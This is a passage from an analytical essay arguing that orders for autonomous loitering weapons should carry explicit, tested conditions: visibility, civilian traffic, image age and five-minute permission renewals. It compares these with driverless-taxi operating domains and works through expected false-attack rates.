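The cases are weaker evidence about the remedies, because a company can learn from videos, complaints and recall reports, while an army may never hear about a wrong attack behind enemy lines. An enemy can also jam renewals or light a fire to make smoke, and taxi companies don't have to plan for that.

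A loitering weapon has an easier task than a driverless taxi in one respect, because it can hold fire without getting in anyone's way. A taxi that stops can block an ambulance, so its designers have to weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of going on. Holding fire can still lead to harm if it lets a tank escape that goes on to kill soldiers or civilians.

### The order rewritten

The original order sent the loitering weapons to attack armoured vehicles in a 10 km by 10 km area from 14:00 to 15:00. With the conditions added, it might read as follows:

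| Condition | Limit | Who or what checks it | If it fails or no report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Only squares that resemble the maker's test sites, and none within 1 km of the road | Staff, using a map and that day's images | Leave the square out |
| Latest images | Less than ten minutes old at launch | Staff | Do not launch |
| Time | 14:00 to 14:40, when the clear-air forecast ends | Weapon's clock | End the search and fly to the disposal area |
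| Visibility | At least 5 km | Reconnaissance drone's camera | Do not renew permission |
| Traffic | No more than 40 civilian vehicles in the area | Drone crew | Do not renew permission |
| Permission | Expires after five minutes | Weapon's clock | Hold fire until a renewal arrives |
| Sensor input | Resembles the test data | Weapon's detector | Do not attack that object |

The numbers in an order should come from conditions that the maker tested together. If the trials covered 5 km visibility only when the sun was high, the order shouldn't allow the weapon's use in 5 km visibility at dusk.

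Suppose the staff leaves out 10 km² of woods, the 3 km² village and a 20 km² strip along the road. The remaining 67 km² has 0.5 civilian vehicles per km² instead of 2, and armoured vehicles are as common there as elsewhere. In 40 minutes the weapons sweep about 33 km². If missed renewals and the detector's mistakes each prevent 5% of the attacks, the expected result is 2.7 correct attacks and 0.15 false ones, so about 5% of attacks are false.

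The commander could also get 2.7 correct attacks by cutting the original search to 36 minutes, but would then expect 0.6 false attacks, four times as many. On a clear, quiet afternoon like this one, the improvement comes from leaving out the road, and the other conditions do little except prevent a few attacks. Those conditions are useful on the afternoon when dust rises at 14:10.

### What such an order costs

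The new order needs a table instead of the original's single sentence, and a tired staff could fill it in wrongly or copy yesterday's numbers. The weapon's maker could help by supplying a card with the limits for each type of ground, much like gunners' firing tables. A properly completed order also lets investigators see what the commander knew about visibility and traffic, as well as whether the strike fell inside the area.

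There are some conditions that no one can observe, such as the number of decoys. The order can at least state that the number is "unknown", and the staff can then work out whether the attack would be acceptable if there were many decoys. If it would not be, and no one can find out more, the commander shouldn't launch.

The order will also keep the weapons on the ground more often. If six independent conditions each hold 90% of the time, all six hold only 53% of the time. Real conditions tend to go together, as Wiesbrock notes of warmth and summer, so the true figure would probably be higher. An enemy can also make the conditions fail on purpose. Burning tyres may bring visibility below the limit, and an enemy who learns about the traffic limit has a reason to keep civilians on the road, even though the law forbids using them as shields.

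Commanders whose weapons keep failing to launch will want looser limits. In California, a company that wants to remove a restricted condition from its autonomous-vehicle permit has to apply for an amendment, and an ordinary car maker must first drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. An army could similarly let the staff tighten a limit at any time, but loosen one only after new trials.

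The strongest objection to the stricter order is that a commander who can't use the loitering weapon may use something worse. If the alternative is to shell the whole valley with unguided rockets, the loitering weapon might kill fewer civilians even with a high false-attack rate. This could justify a looser limit in that case, but the staff would need to estimate the harm from both weapons. If the alternative is to wait until the dust settles, or to send a crewed aircraft whose pilot can look at the road first, the force will hit fewer targets under the stricter order but probably won't kill more civilians.
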